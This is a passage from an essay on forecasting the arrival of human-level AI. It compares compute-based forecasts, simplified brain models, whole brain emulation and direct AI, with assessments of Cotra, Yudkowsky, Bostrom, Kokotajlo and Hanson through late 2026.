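Cotra measured this growth in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same computer provides twice as much effective compute. Alexander reports that her assumptions implied growth of about 3.6-fold per year, but the actual rate between 2020 and 2025 was closer to 10.7-fold. The next table shows how long it would take at each rate to get from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to three targets.

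| Training target | FLOP | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 10²⁴ | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| A trillion times GPT-3 | 10³⁵ | 22 | 12 |
| Evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ | 32 | 17 |

The middle row shows roughly the gap that Alexander thinks developers had to close. Constant growth at Cotra's rate would close it by about 2042. She expected some kinds of growth to slow, and her median date was around 2050. Dates this far ahead depend heavily on hardware trends. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the whole model added little to the assumption that Moore's law, the historical growth in chip performance, would continue. Given enough growth, developers can eventually afford any finite amount of computation, including enough to repeat evolution. Alexander replied that the model was still useful because it calculated when they could afford it.

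### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought that nobody could use biological quantities to predict when AI will arrive. A brain uses about 20 watts, he pointed out, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Computers use energy so differently from brains that the comparison is useless. He expected the first AGI to differ just as much from brains in how it uses computation.

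He argued that AI's arrival depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec could plot the available computing power on a graph, but nobody could plot the other two factors, so nobody could tell when there would be enough computing power to build AI.

This is compatible with a compute ceiling. Yudkowsky was confident that people could in principle build a mind with less computation than a brain uses. He objected to treating the year when hardware reaches the ceiling as an estimate of when AI will arrive. Somebody may find a method that needs less computation before then, or there may still be no working program even after the hardware is available.

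Cotra's model did allow for growing knowledge by assuming that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given task every two to three years. Yudkowsky argued that, at that rate, a program using the methods of 2006 should have been able to play Go at a professional level with only 8 to 16 times as much computation as AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat leading professionals in 2016 and 2017. He found this absurd, because in 2006 researchers could barely train neural networks with many layers. A steady rate of improvement does not capture discoveries that make a task possible when no realistic amount of extra computing would have been enough before.

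In the same piece, which he wrote partly as a dialogue, an imaginary Open Philanthropy asked how he could know that Cotra's date was too late if it was not even a rough upper bound. He conceded that this had some force and separated the two claims. He thought people could learn very little about dates from the anchors, and independently of them, he thought AGI would probably arrive well before 2050.

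### How the forecast fared

By February 2026, when Alexander looked back at the dispute, most forecasts of AGI ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 in 2022, and her original date now looked about twenty years too late.

Alexander traces most of the error to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient per year, but they improved by about 200%. Her estimates of how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper were close. Her main source for the algorithmic estimate was a study of how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. Alexander thinks this made progress look slow because researchers had already found the easy improvements for that task, while the most advanced AI still had a lot of room to improve. Cotra had warned that she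 had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the model.

The anchors mattered less. According to Alexander, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network that plans over hours or days barely changes the result. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, the model's forecast date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

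This record supports part of each side's case. Yudkowsky was right that the model's date was too late and that people would find methods that needed less computation sooner than it assumed. But he had expected those methods to require a change of approach that nobody could express as a growth rate, and he had doubted that the existing approach would get much further. Alexander thinks that progress came mostly from bigger data centres and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra had supposed. One critic of Alexander's verdict counts the "reasoning" models that appeared in 2024, which do much more computation while answering a question, as the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Alexander considers them important but too small a change to account for an error of twenty years.

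## Why simplified brain models might come before a full emulation

Researchers could learn enough from the brain to build a simpler system that is just as intelligent. In the earlier formula, T = min(E, N, D), this neuromorphic AGI would arrive at time N, before a full emulation at time E. How likely this is depends on whether a brain is easier to simplify or to copy.

### Replacing groups of neurons with something cheaper

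Modelling the chemistry of one neuron can take almost unlimited computation. Bostrom argued in 1998 that intelligence probably doesn't depend on most of that chemistry, and that simple, standardised elements could replace real neurons. He thought a network could be intelligent under many different rules for how its neurons respond and how quickly.

This supports his argument that people who can simulate a brain neuron by neuron could probably also replace modules of 1,000 neurons with something that takes less computation. For example, if 100 noisy neurons in a module all carry the same signal, a program can store that signal as a single number.

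A simplified brain model could need about a thousandth of the computing power of a full simulation. By Bostrom's figures, simulating every neuron takes 10¹⁷ operations per second, which is about a million per neuron and a billion per module. Moravec's lower estimate of 10¹⁴ implies a thousand per neuron and a million per module. The difference is about ten doublings of computer speed, so at the doubling times Bostrom considered, the hardware for a simplified brain would be ready 10 to 15 years sooner.

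Bostrom allowed that people might have to build a whole brain before they could build such modules, and this could easily be true. What a module does depends partly on the signals it receives from everywhere else, and a complete emulation would be the easiest place to study it. Researchers could record everything, swap one module for a simpler one and see whether the behaviour changed. Sandberg and Bostrom later called emulation "an ideal test bed" for neuroscience. But a human emulation would already be human-level AI, so modules developed this way would not make human-level AI arrive any sooner.

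Saving computation also matters less now that experimental data is the main constraint. To come before a full emulation, a simplified model would have to require less information about the brain as well as less computing power. Bostrom guessed that the brain uses very few learning rules, perhaps two or three, and that cameras, microphones and robot limbs could supply the experience to learn from. If so, researchers would need the rules and a suitable starting architecture, but not the details of 86 billion neurons.

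He acknowledged that this could fail if each human ability relies on its own complicated, inborn wiring. He also thought in 1998 that scientists were not very far from knowing the learning rules. Scientists still don't know these rules, so he may have been right about the order of events but much too optimistic about the dates.

### Spillover from unfinished emulations

Bostrom later gave a second argument, which does not depend on saving computation, in a 2014 article for The Conversation. He thought researchers would produce a cruder emulation, with a distorted, roughly human mind, before they could copy a person's beliefs and personality. Even earlier, he thought, their work would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI".

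Bostrom thought neuromorphic AI could arrive before a full emulation because its builders can stop studying the brain once they know enough. People already knew that the brain is a neural network, that it learns from rewards and that it processes perceptions in a hierarchy. Bostrom suggested that a few more such principles might be enough to build a working system. An emulation project would study brains closely for decades and might well discover those principles before it finished.

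Some people who want emulation also want the research to have other uses. Sandberg and Bostrom listed AI and pattern recognition among the possible uses of partial results. Schons describes emulation models as tools for finding nature's computational solutions so that people can use them elsewhere.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, introduces the term "partial brain emulation" for anything that reproduces some of the features that make human brains powerful, such as an accurate long-term model of a single neuron. The essay argues that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems on the way to emulation would give AI developers useful new abilities without producing an emulation, and that a research programme is much more likely to end up in this range than to finish.

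According to the essay, progress will probably be gradual because some parts of the problem are much easier than others. Researchers can work on small brains before large ones, and on fast electrical signals before the slow chemical changes that support memory. There is no obvious reason for them to gain all the useful knowledge only at the end.

Emulation projects may also turn into neuromorphic AI projects by taking shortcuts. If researchers cannot measure how part of a brain works, they may substitute an artificial network for that part and train it until the whole model performs well. This training favors whatever improves performance, whether or not a human brain works that way, so the model could become steadily more capable without becoming a more faithful copy.

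The figures of 5% and 95% are only illustrative, and the essay offers no way to measure a project's progress. The value of partial results would depend heavily on which problems researchers solved first. The essay concedes that an emulation of only the brain's electrical activity, which could not learn, might be about as useful as a modern language model. Partial results would therefore matter most if they included the brain's learning rules. An emulation that meets criterion 4 also needs those rules, so if researchers worked them out before finishing the scan, AI developers would have some time to use them before the emulation was complete.

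So far there is little evidence of such spillover. According to the essay, few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI because neuroscience has not yet got very far. If so, the lack of spillover today does not count against the argument. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), however, traces AI's major leaps back to neuroscience. At least one company is betting on spillover. The essay reports that Flourish has raised $500 million and that one of its neuroscientists wants to collect data to help discover the brain's "core algorithm".

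Participants in a two-day workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit also concluded that neuromorphic AI would probably arrive before emulation. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the results. The participants' best guess was that people should not speed up emulation technology, because doing so would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner. The report acknowledged many shortcomings in how it gathered these opinions, so they are little more than the view of one small, like-minded group.

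One reader of the workshop's report did not see why neuromorphic AI should come before brain emulation. The reader argued that working models of neurons are only components, and that having them doesn't tell people how to build a mind any more than having transistors does. Another reader replied that evolution has already shaped neurons for producing intelligence, and that the brain is a working example of how to arrange them. This is a good reply if researchers can copy the general arrangement from a small sample of tissue. But if they need a map of the whole brain, they will have done much of the work of emulating it by the time they have one.

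### How copying could come first

The same kind of formula that Sandberg used for emulation shows where the disagreement lies. A simplified model needs less powerful hardware, which will be ready at some date H, and an understanding of the brain's working principles, which people will reach at some date P:

N = max(H, P)

The hardware for neuromorphic AGI will be available no later than the hardware for emulation. If the neuroscience needed for emulation included the brain's working principles, those principles would also be known by the time that neuroscience was complete, so neuromorphic AGI could not be delayed longer than emulation. But emulation may not require knowing those principles, in which case they could be discovered after the neuroscience for emulation is complete, or never.

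Sandberg and Bostrom's view that builders need little understanding of the whole brain applies only to copying it. Simplifying it takes more understanding, just as someone can photocopy a book in a language they can't read but can't write a shorter version of it. A modeller who wants to replace a thousand neurons with something simpler has to know what those neurons do.

Abstract models therefore need less computing power than emulation but more understanding of the brain. Eth similarly writes that neuromorphic AGI requires a better conceptual grasp of the brain, while emulation requires more hardware and more knowledge of details. Eth also argues that tiny probes for recording inside living brains would favour emulation over neuromorphic AI, because emulation is unlikely to succeed without them. If the tools for measuring brains improve quickly and theories of the brain don't, emulation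 could come first.

The first emulations may also need more detail than later ones, as some participants in the 2007 workshop suspected, because the natural way to find out which details are unnecessary is to remove them from a working emulation and see whether it still works. This closely resembles the exception in Bostrom's argument about modules.

However, researchers could start the experiments before a human emulation exists by looking for shortcuts in an emulated fly or mouse. On Schons's optimistic schedule, a mouse emulation would arrive in the 2030s and a human one in the late 2040s, so researchers would have roughly ten years to simplify a complete mammalian brain. Mouse and human brains are built from similar cells, so some of the shortcuts should carry over. It is much less certain that a simplified and enlarged mouse brain would have human intelligence.

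### Randal Koene on understanding the brain

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000 and attended the 2007 workshop, takes a position between these views. In MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), he agreed that builders do not need to understand the brain completely, but he questioned how clearly anyone can separate modelling from understanding. Biologists increasingly regard a good model of a complex system as a way of understanding it.

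Koene proposed dividing the brain into small parts and treating each as a black box. Researchers would decide which signals matter, record each part's inputs and outputs, and find a mathematical function that turns the inputs into the outputs, a method engineers call system identification. His main example was Ted Berger's use of this method to develop a prosthesis for the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. Koene thought that many parts of the brain might need only the timing and patterns of spikes, while others would require more detail, though he called this "strictly a hunch".

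He criticized the 2008 roadmap for concentrating on brain structure and including too little about how to identify these functions. His plan requires more understanding of the brain's small parts than the roadmap does, but it still doesn't require a general theory of how those parts add up to a mind.

The plan also makes it harder to separate emulation from simplified models. Once researchers had identified the functions, Koene expected them to design efficient processors for the most common ones. This is very close to replacing modules of neurons with something that needs less computation, and it would happen before the emulation was complete. But the builders would still need to know how the parts connect. If that information came only from a whole-brain scan, the first simplified brain might also be the first emulation.

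Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, was more doubtful that anyone could copy a brain without working out how it operates. If people have to understand the brain's algorithms before they can emulate it, they could write a program that uses those algorithms and leaves out most of the biology. Neuromorphic AGI would then almost certainly come first. Byrnes's disagreement with the roadmap is probably the most important one for deciding whether neuromorphic AGI comes before emulation.

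### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Two large European projects tried to model the brain in detail. The neuroscientist Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, Switzerland, in 2005, and said in 2009 that people could build a model of the human brain within ten years. In 2015 his team published a model of a small piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The model's neurons had realistic branching shapes and ion channels, roughly level 5 in the roadmap's table. The simulation reproduced several activity patterns that experimenters had seen in real tissue.

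The Blue Brain model did not show any intelligence, but this is weak evidence against emulation. The model represented a tiny fraction of a rat's brain, with no body to control and no problems to solve, and a real piece of cortex that size would not do anything intelligent on its own either. The model's wiring was also partly guesswork, so the project never tested what an accurate copy would do.

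The Human Brain Project, launched by the European Union in 2013 with Markram among its leaders, originally aimed to simulate a whole human brain within a decade. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its management and narrow aims. The project then changed its leadership and put more effort into shared data and computing tools. It ended in 2023, after spending about €600 million, without simulating a human brain.

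The project did produce a kind of spillover by supporting two computers designed for networks of simplified spiking neurons, SpiNNaker in Manchester and BrainScaleS in Heidelberg. SpiNNaker has a million processor cores. Both machines can run such networks efficiently, but researchers still have to work out which network to run, and neither machine has led to a system with anything like general intelligence.

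IBM's TrueNorth chip, partly funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, has a million simple neurons and uses less than a tenth of a watt. Researchers later got it to classify images, so very simple neurons were enough for a useful task, as Bostrom had expected. But they did this mainly by adapting training methods from deep learning, not by using new discoveries about the brain.

These projects give little support to the idea that partial success at emulation quickly leads to better AI. They don't refute it either, since none of them got far enough to reveal how a brain learns. Any such benefit to AI would have to come from considerably more successful research.

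### Models that predict brain activity

Other researchers leave out the biology and train artificial neural networks to predict what neurons will do. They record an animal's brain activity r while it sees or hears a stimulus s, then build a network F with adjustable parameters θ that produces a prediction:

r̂ = F(s, θ)

Training adjusts the model's parameters θ until its predictions r̂ are close to the recordings r. Even a very accurate model of this kind is a simulation, not an emulation.

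In 2025 researchers at Stanford Medicine and elsewhere used this method to build a "digital twin" of the part of a mouse's brain that handles vision. Bai (2025), in *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research*, reports that the model predicts how neurons respond to images. It also works for stimuli unlike those in its training data, and can predict some anatomical features of the neurons. A model that had only memorised its recordings could do neither, so this one seems to have captured something about how the tissue is organised.

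The mouse model partly answers Bostrom's worry that nobody could replace a piece of brain without first building a whole one. Researchers made a program that can substitute for a brain region, at least for predicting its activity, long before anyone could emulate a mouse. But they did not have to connect it to the rest of a brain. In a living mouse, the visual cortex constantly exchanges signals with other regions, so small errors could build up. The model also predicts only how neurons respond to what a mouse sees, and does not produce the mouse's behavior.

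The mouse model has larger successors. Stanford's *The Enigma Project* describes models with about a billion parameters that learn from neural activity, visual stimuli and behaviour together. They are transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. In March 2026 Meta released a model that predicts how the human brain responds to almost any sight or sound. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* lists better AI systems among the model's intended uses. That is still a hope, and so far the clearest transfer has been from AI into neuroscience.

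The Stanford Digital Brain Project, announced in November 2026, will try this approach on people. The Transmitter reports that the team wants about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 volunteers, or about 140 hours each. The project will combine MRI, which shows where activity occurs but is slow, with magnetic sensors, which track activity millisecond by millisecond but locate it poorly. The project has not yet produced any results about intelligence. According to *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026), the team was still waiting on 11 November for an ethics board's approval to recruit volunteers.

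The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute proposes that a model forced to match both kinds of scan, along with people's behaviour, will reveal brain activity in finer detail than either scanner can. If this worked, it would matter a great deal to neuromorphic AI, because the data for simplified brain models would be much cheaper than a microscopic scan. But the MRI scanner's resolution is about a millimetre, and a cubic millimetre of human brain contains about 70,000 neurons on average. A vast number of circuits could produce the same total signal, so the model might match every scan and still be wrong about how the brain works.

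The team plans to test its model on new conditions and against simpler models. For AI timelines, it would be more useful to compare two networks that differ only in whether they were trained on brain recordings. Both might learn to describe scenes and answer questions about them, since language models can already do this without brain data. If the network trained on recordings learned new skills from far fewer examples than the other, that would be the first good evidence that this kind of brain data could provide a shortcut to AGI.

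## AI that does not copy the brain

Engineers could also reach human-level AI without learning much more about the brain, by building or training something that works differently. In the formula T = min(E, N, D), D is the time when this direct AGI arrives. People built aeroplanes while they still understood very little about how birds fly. This is a reason to doubt the view, held by some people, that direct AGI will arrive late because the human brain is extremely complicated and nobody fully understands it.

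### Birds and aeroplanes

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) argues that the brain's complexity, mystery and efficiency are almost no evidence that transformative AI will be hard to build. Evolution tends to produce complicated and efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would work, so the brain would look much the same whether or not there was an easy way to build AI.

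This is an argument about how much a fact should change someone's mind. Let C be the fact that the brain is complicated. Then:

odds that AI is easy, given C = odds before × P(C | AI is easy) ÷ P(C | AI is hard)

Suppose the brain is certain to be complicated if AI is hard to build, and 95% likely to be complicated if AI is easy to build. Someone who began with a 50% chance that AI is easy should lower it only to about 49% on learning that the brain is complicated.

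Kokotajlo asks what the brain would look like if a very simple neural network ten times its size could match its abilities. A brain that large would use ten times as much energy and make birth even more difficult. It would also need ten times as much learning, which would mean a much longer childhood and more chances to die before reproducing. Evolution would therefore favour instincts and special-purpose circuits over bigger brains and longer childhoods, and many such improvements could accumulate over millions of generations. Some of the brain's complexity may also serve to make animals want to survive and reproduce, without making them cleverer. Few of these pressures apply to engineers building AI in data centres.

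People managed to build aeroplanes despite gaps in their understanding of bird flight. A sceptic in the 1890s could have truthfully objected that nobody knew how buzzards soar without flapping or how birds steer without crashing. Kokotajlo guessed that the main obstacle had been the power-to-weight ratio of engines. He found that the Wright brothers' engine came close to bird muscle on this measure, and then had a research assistant collect figures for other engines. The ratio improved over time, and powered flight arrived at about the point where engines matched bird muscle. He concluded that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but not in which decade. The data are patchy, but he made his guess before he saw them, which makes the fit more impressive.

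The size of a neural network and the length of its training might play the same part in AI. If so, AGI should arrive within a few years of developers being able to train a brain-sized network for the equivalent of a human lifetime. Kokotajlo thought the history of flight was only weak evidence for this. He was much more confident that people should stop citing the brain's complexity as a reason to expect AI to take a long time.

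### Whether flight is a fair comparison

Flight may be a misleadingly easy case. It evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, which suggests that many different designs can fly. Human-level intelligence evolved only once, so there may be far fewer ways to produce it. Engineers in 1900 also knew from physics that power and weight mattered for flight, whereas in 2021 nobody knew which quantities mattered most for intelligence. Knowing the right quantities is not always enough. Physicists have known for decades roughly how hot and dense fusion fuel must be, and for how long, but nobody has built a commercial fusion power station.

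Kokotajlo replies that having more of the key quantity makes the design problem easier. A much more powerful engine would not have made Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine work, but it would have let many cruder designs fly. Similarly, a bigger network would not make a bad program work, but it should make a good enough program easier to find. Evidence for this already existed in 2021, because neural networks had improved steadily as developers made them larger.

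The objection is a good reason not to forecast AGI's date from the date when training matches a human lifetime. It gives much weaker support to the claim that the brain's complexity shows AI is hard, because flight and fusion differ in many ways besides the complexity of their natural examples. Kokotajlo himself wanted a wider study of attempts to design something that already existed in nature.

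Kokotajlo also said that a sound objection based on the brain would have to show that transformative AI requires some particular feature of the brain, and that developers won't find a way to supply it soon after they have enough computing power. He tried this with data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. A machine that manages a company or designs new chips cannot practise on millions of examples, and if it learns slowly, its skills may be out of date before it has finished learning them. Larger networks learn from fewer examples, but the trend might not reach human efficiency for a very long time. He thought this was a good argument but did not accept it, because he had not checked its premises and suspected that somebody in 1895 could have made an equally plausible case about the energy efficiency of birds.

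### Hanson's case for copying first

Robin Hanson also begins with the brain's complexity but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he suggested that designing an intelligent system from scratch might be one of the hardest design tasks people ever attempt. In that case, computers could match the brain's power well before anyone knew how to program them with human intelligence. He thought neuroscientists might by then understand small units of the brain, such as synapses or single cells, without understanding how the whole brain is organised. Somebody could take a brain apart, record the state and connections of each unit, and run the result as an "upload", his word then for an emulation.

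Hanson compared brain emulation to porting a program, or moving it to a new kind of computer without rewriting it. A programmer can port a program without knowing how it works "if one understands the language it was written in". This is a good comparison, and it also shows why emulation has been so slow. The brain's language includes the rules by which synapses change, which neuroscientists do not yet understand.

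Hanson's evidence that writing the software would take a long time came mainly from AI researchers. He had been one from 1985 to 1993. In 2012 he began asking people who had worked in a field of AI for about twenty years how far the field had come towards human-level ability in that time. He published the answers in *AI Progress Estimate* and kept adding to them until 2017. The last column of the table shows how long the rest of the distance would take at the same rate.

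| Field | Researcher | Distance covered in 20 years | Years left at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell | 5% | 380 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan | 10% | 180 |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie | 20% | 80 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar | Less than 1% | More than 1,980 |
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings | Already past human level | 0 |

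Hanson's own estimate was 5% to 10%, and most of the people he asked gave similar figures. In a talk about his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, he said that at this rate, AI built by gradually improving software would take two to four centuries. He expected emulations, or "ems", to become cheap much sooner, "within perhaps a century" according to the book's website. One critic, in *AGI Timelines* (2016), called slow progress in other kinds of AI one of the book's most important assumptions.

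Hanson's estimate of centuries depends heavily on whom he asked. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* shows that the same method gives 372 years with his informal sample but only 36 years with a larger 2016 survey of AI researchers. For people in that survey with at least twenty years in their field, it gives 142 years. Two thirds of the larger group thought progress was speeding up, as did 44% of the people in Hanson's sample who answered that question.

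Extrapolating in a straight line is a more basic problem. The computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold in the twenty years before Hanson's first survey. If 372 more years of progress at the same rate also required the same growth in computing, it would multiply computing power by:

1000^(372 ÷ 20) ≈ 10⁵⁶

That is implausibly large compared with the 10⁴¹ FLOP that Cotra estimated for all of animal evolution. It is much more likely that the researchers' percentages would rise faster as AI approached human ability. They might have judged that a program as clever as a chimpanzee had covered very little of the distance to human ability, even though a human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's.

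Hanson gave other reasons in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He argued that innovation mostly consists of many small improvements, and that the AI boom of the time looked like earlier ones. He had left graduate school in 1983 because impressive demonstrations convinced him that human-level AI was near, and he had since learned to distrust that feeling.

### How Hanson's view changed

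*The Age of Em* gave at least a 5% chance that its analysis would be a useful guide to the future. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson raised this to 80%. The main change in his view was that he now thought emulations ("ems") could compete even if other software was already doing most mental work when they appeared, so his scenario depended less on ems coming first. Other software has an advantage over people partly because computers keep improving and brains don't. Ems would remove that advantage by running on the same computers, and Hanson expected them to win back many jobs.

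This could be right even if direct AI reaches human level decades before emulation does, so the 80% is not an estimate of the chance that emulation comes first. It also assumes that no single team will suddenly invent a system that does nearly everything better than people and ems.

Hanson changed his mind very little about whether brain emulation or other AI would come first. He wrote *When will computers be smarter than humans* when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news. In it, he gave a median date of about 2150 for human-level AI and was "pretty sure" it would not come within thirty years. He thought emulation was only "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to get there first, and in 2024 AISafety.info still listed him as expecting emulation first. By June 2026 he was using language models as research assistants but thought they "can't be trusted on their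 own", as quoted in Zvi's *AI #170*.

### The record to December 2026

Mathematics offers some of the clearest evidence of how far direct AI has come. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, described the result on his blog that month. He had already said in September that he doesn't expect to prove another theorem that anyone needs him to prove, as quoted in Tabarrok (2026), *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*.

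Progress in software has been almost as striking. According to Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, models now complete software tasks that would take a professional a full day. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025, and two months later he described them as "alien tools" that were shaking his profession. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes a stronger claim, but only about tasks whose results are easy to check. An agent can work on a program for a long time if tests keep showing it whether the program works, but much human work has no such tests.

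AI also does a growing share of the work of building AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* tracks this with "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up coding at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so the update extrapolates (uplift − 1). If this doubled from 0.5 to 1, for example, coding would go from 1.5 to 2 times its unaided speed. Redwood Research expected faster AI progress in 2026 than in 2025, partly because of such help.

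Brain emulation is far behind AI that does not copy the brain. The best models of the worm and the fly still cannot learn, and nobody has a complete wiring map of a mouse brain. A human emulation would also be expensive to run. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that each emulation would need about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. At that rate, all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulated people.

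The claim that another route will reach AGI before emulation does has therefore held up very well. It won't be settled until somebody builds a system that everyone accepts as AGI. But even Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is in the late 2040s, so emulation would come first only if direct AI stalled below human level for decades.

Later events have also supported Kokotajlo's argument. Language models still learn from far more text than a person could read in a lifetime, and neuroscientists still don't know the brain's learning rules, but AI systems could prove famous conjectures before either problem was solved. The prediction that AGI would follow within a few years of brain-scale training is harder to judge, because Kokotajlo deliberately left the milestone vague. By 2023, GPT-4's training had used more computation than a human brain does in a lifetime, but models are further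 from the brain in size. GPT-3 had 175 billion adjustable connections, about a thousandth of the human brain's 170 trillion synapses, and even a model with a trillion connections would have 170 times fewer than the brain.

Hanson was right that computers would match the brain's power well before anyone could give them human intelligence. He assumed in 1994 that running a brain would take about 10¹⁵ instructions per second, and a supercomputer reached roughly that speed in 2008. If Scott Alexander's account of the past few years is correct, Hanson may also have been right that progress comes mostly from many small improvements. But small improvements can accumulate quickly when spending and computing power grow exponentially, and the forecast that human-level AI would take centuries now looks badly wrong. The most impressive demonstration Hanson saw at an AI conference in 2012 was a program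 that described short videos in sentences, and judges rated only 26.7% of those sentences as true.

His comparison between porting a program and writing one also left out what developers ended up doing. They wrote a fairly short training program, which adjusted billions of numbers to find the rules a language model uses to answer questions. Like porting, this can produce software that its makers do not understand. Emulation's supposed advantage was that people could build it without a theory of intelligence, and direct AI turned out to share that advantage.

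### Whether AGI has already arrived

Disagreement about present systems is partly about words. Cowen (2026), in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, accepts that very powerful AI exists but doubts that AGI is a well-defined concept, because he sees a continuum with no particular point at which AI becomes general. Aaronson thinks the Singularity has already started and is "wildly unevenly distributed", noting that he still unloads his own dishwasher. His test is whether the news of September 2026, sent back twenty years, would have looked like the start of the Singularity, and he is sure it would. This is a fair way to avoid raising the standard as AI improves, but it tests how surprising AI has become rather than whether AI can do the full range of human intellectual work.

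There are good reasons to doubt that AI can yet do work whose quality is hard to judge. The huge software tasks that Redwood Research describes are easy to verify, so success at them is weak evidence of that ability. In the remark Zvi quotes, Hanson says language models give decent first attempts and feedback, though he does not trust them to work alone.

AI's abilities are also very uneven. *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 essay by Scott Alexander, calls them "spiky" and suggests that an AI may beat experts because it is vastly superhuman in some ways, even though it is still foolish in others. For example, it might get distracted and forget the problem it was working on. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu regards intelligence as general-purpose and well adapted to its surroundings, and suspects that AI labs may be creating "distorted intelligence"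 instead.

An emulation would not share direct AI's pattern of strengths and weaknesses. It would have a person's common sense and a person's slowness at algebra. If closing the remaining gaps in direct AI required copying a brain, emulation would still be a useful bound on AGI. But most of these gaps have been narrowing, and nobody has shown that closing any of them requires it.

A machine can be very capable before it changes the economy much, so whether AI is already transformative is a separate question. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来* ("AI and our economic future"), compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. If AI can instantly do 80 hours of a 100-hour project, the project goes five times faster, but improving the AI does not speed it up further until the AI can also do some of the remaining 20 hours.

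Jones, who wrote the article before joining Anthropic's staff in mid-2026, notes that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. He thinks growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automated almost all the weak links, though this might take decades. By this measure, AI is not yet transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution, although it has clearly transformed mathematics and programming. Cheap emulations could remove many of the same weak links because they could do any mental work that people do, but physical work would still limit growth until there were enough capable robots.

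### Is deep learning a simplified brain?

Modern AI borrowed from the study of brains and animals. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a mathematical neuron that fires when its inputs reach a threshold. The layered networks that later learned to recognise images drew heavily on experiments on the visual system of cats. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, came partly from psychologists' research on how animals learn. A strict reader could therefore say that simplified brain models, not direct AI, have overtaken emulation.

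Much of what makes current AI systems work did not come from studying the brain. Backpropagation, the usual method of training a network, calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it to reduce that error. It is unclear whether the brain does anything similar. Engineers designed the transformers behind language models largely to process text efficiently on parallel chips.

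*Brains, Planes, Blimps, and Algorithms* compares the dispute to asking whether a plane is more like a bird or a blimp, and argues that it is more like a bird. The Wright brothers studied birds, developed simple models of lift, tested them in wind tunnels and built a machine with wings but no feathers. On this view, a neural network resembles a brain in the way that matters, even though its parts are different.

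The answer also depends on the definition of neuromorphic AI. Deep learning might qualify under Eth's looser definition but not under the Alignment Forum's. Calling deep learning direct AI is clearer, because its developers are not trying to reproduce the brain's mechanisms.

The date of AGI doesn't depend on how deep learning is labelled. If deep learning reaches human level first, T comes before E whether it counts as N or D. A forecaster only has to avoid counting it as both a simplified brain and direct AI, because that would make one possible route to AGI look like two.

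Whether deep learning counts as brain-like matters more for what else people infer from its success. If it succeeded because it resembles the brain, then the brain's size and lifetime of learning are better guides to how much computing AI needs, and Kokotajlo's milestone is more than a convenient round number. Its success would also support Bostrom's argument that a few principles taken from the brain are enough. If the resemblance is superficial, deep learning's success provides little evidence about either claim.

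It also matters to anyone deciding whether to fund brain research. AI borrowed ideas from neuroscience decades ago, but that does not show that new discoveries about the brain would speed up AI progress today. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts neuroscience's expected contribution to AI progress so low that spending another $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day. This estimate is rough, and it could prove far too low if researchers discover the brain's learning rules.

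## How forecasters have used the bound

In 2009 the Singularity Institute released a web-based forecasting tool called The Uncertain Future. Users answered questions about computers, brains and money, and the tool calculated what their answers implied about the date of human-level AI. It treated brain emulation as one of two routes to AI, so its users were implicitly applying the bound.

Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009), in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, presented the tool as an alternative to telling stories about the future. They complained that the best-known futurists concentrate on a single scenario, often without saying how likely it is. Users had to enter a probability distribution for each question, with experts' views listed beside it. Splitting up the problem also let two people who disagreed about AI find out whether they really disagreed about something more specific,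 such as the future of microchips. For many users, the scenario they thought most likely had less than half of the total probability.

### How the tool worked

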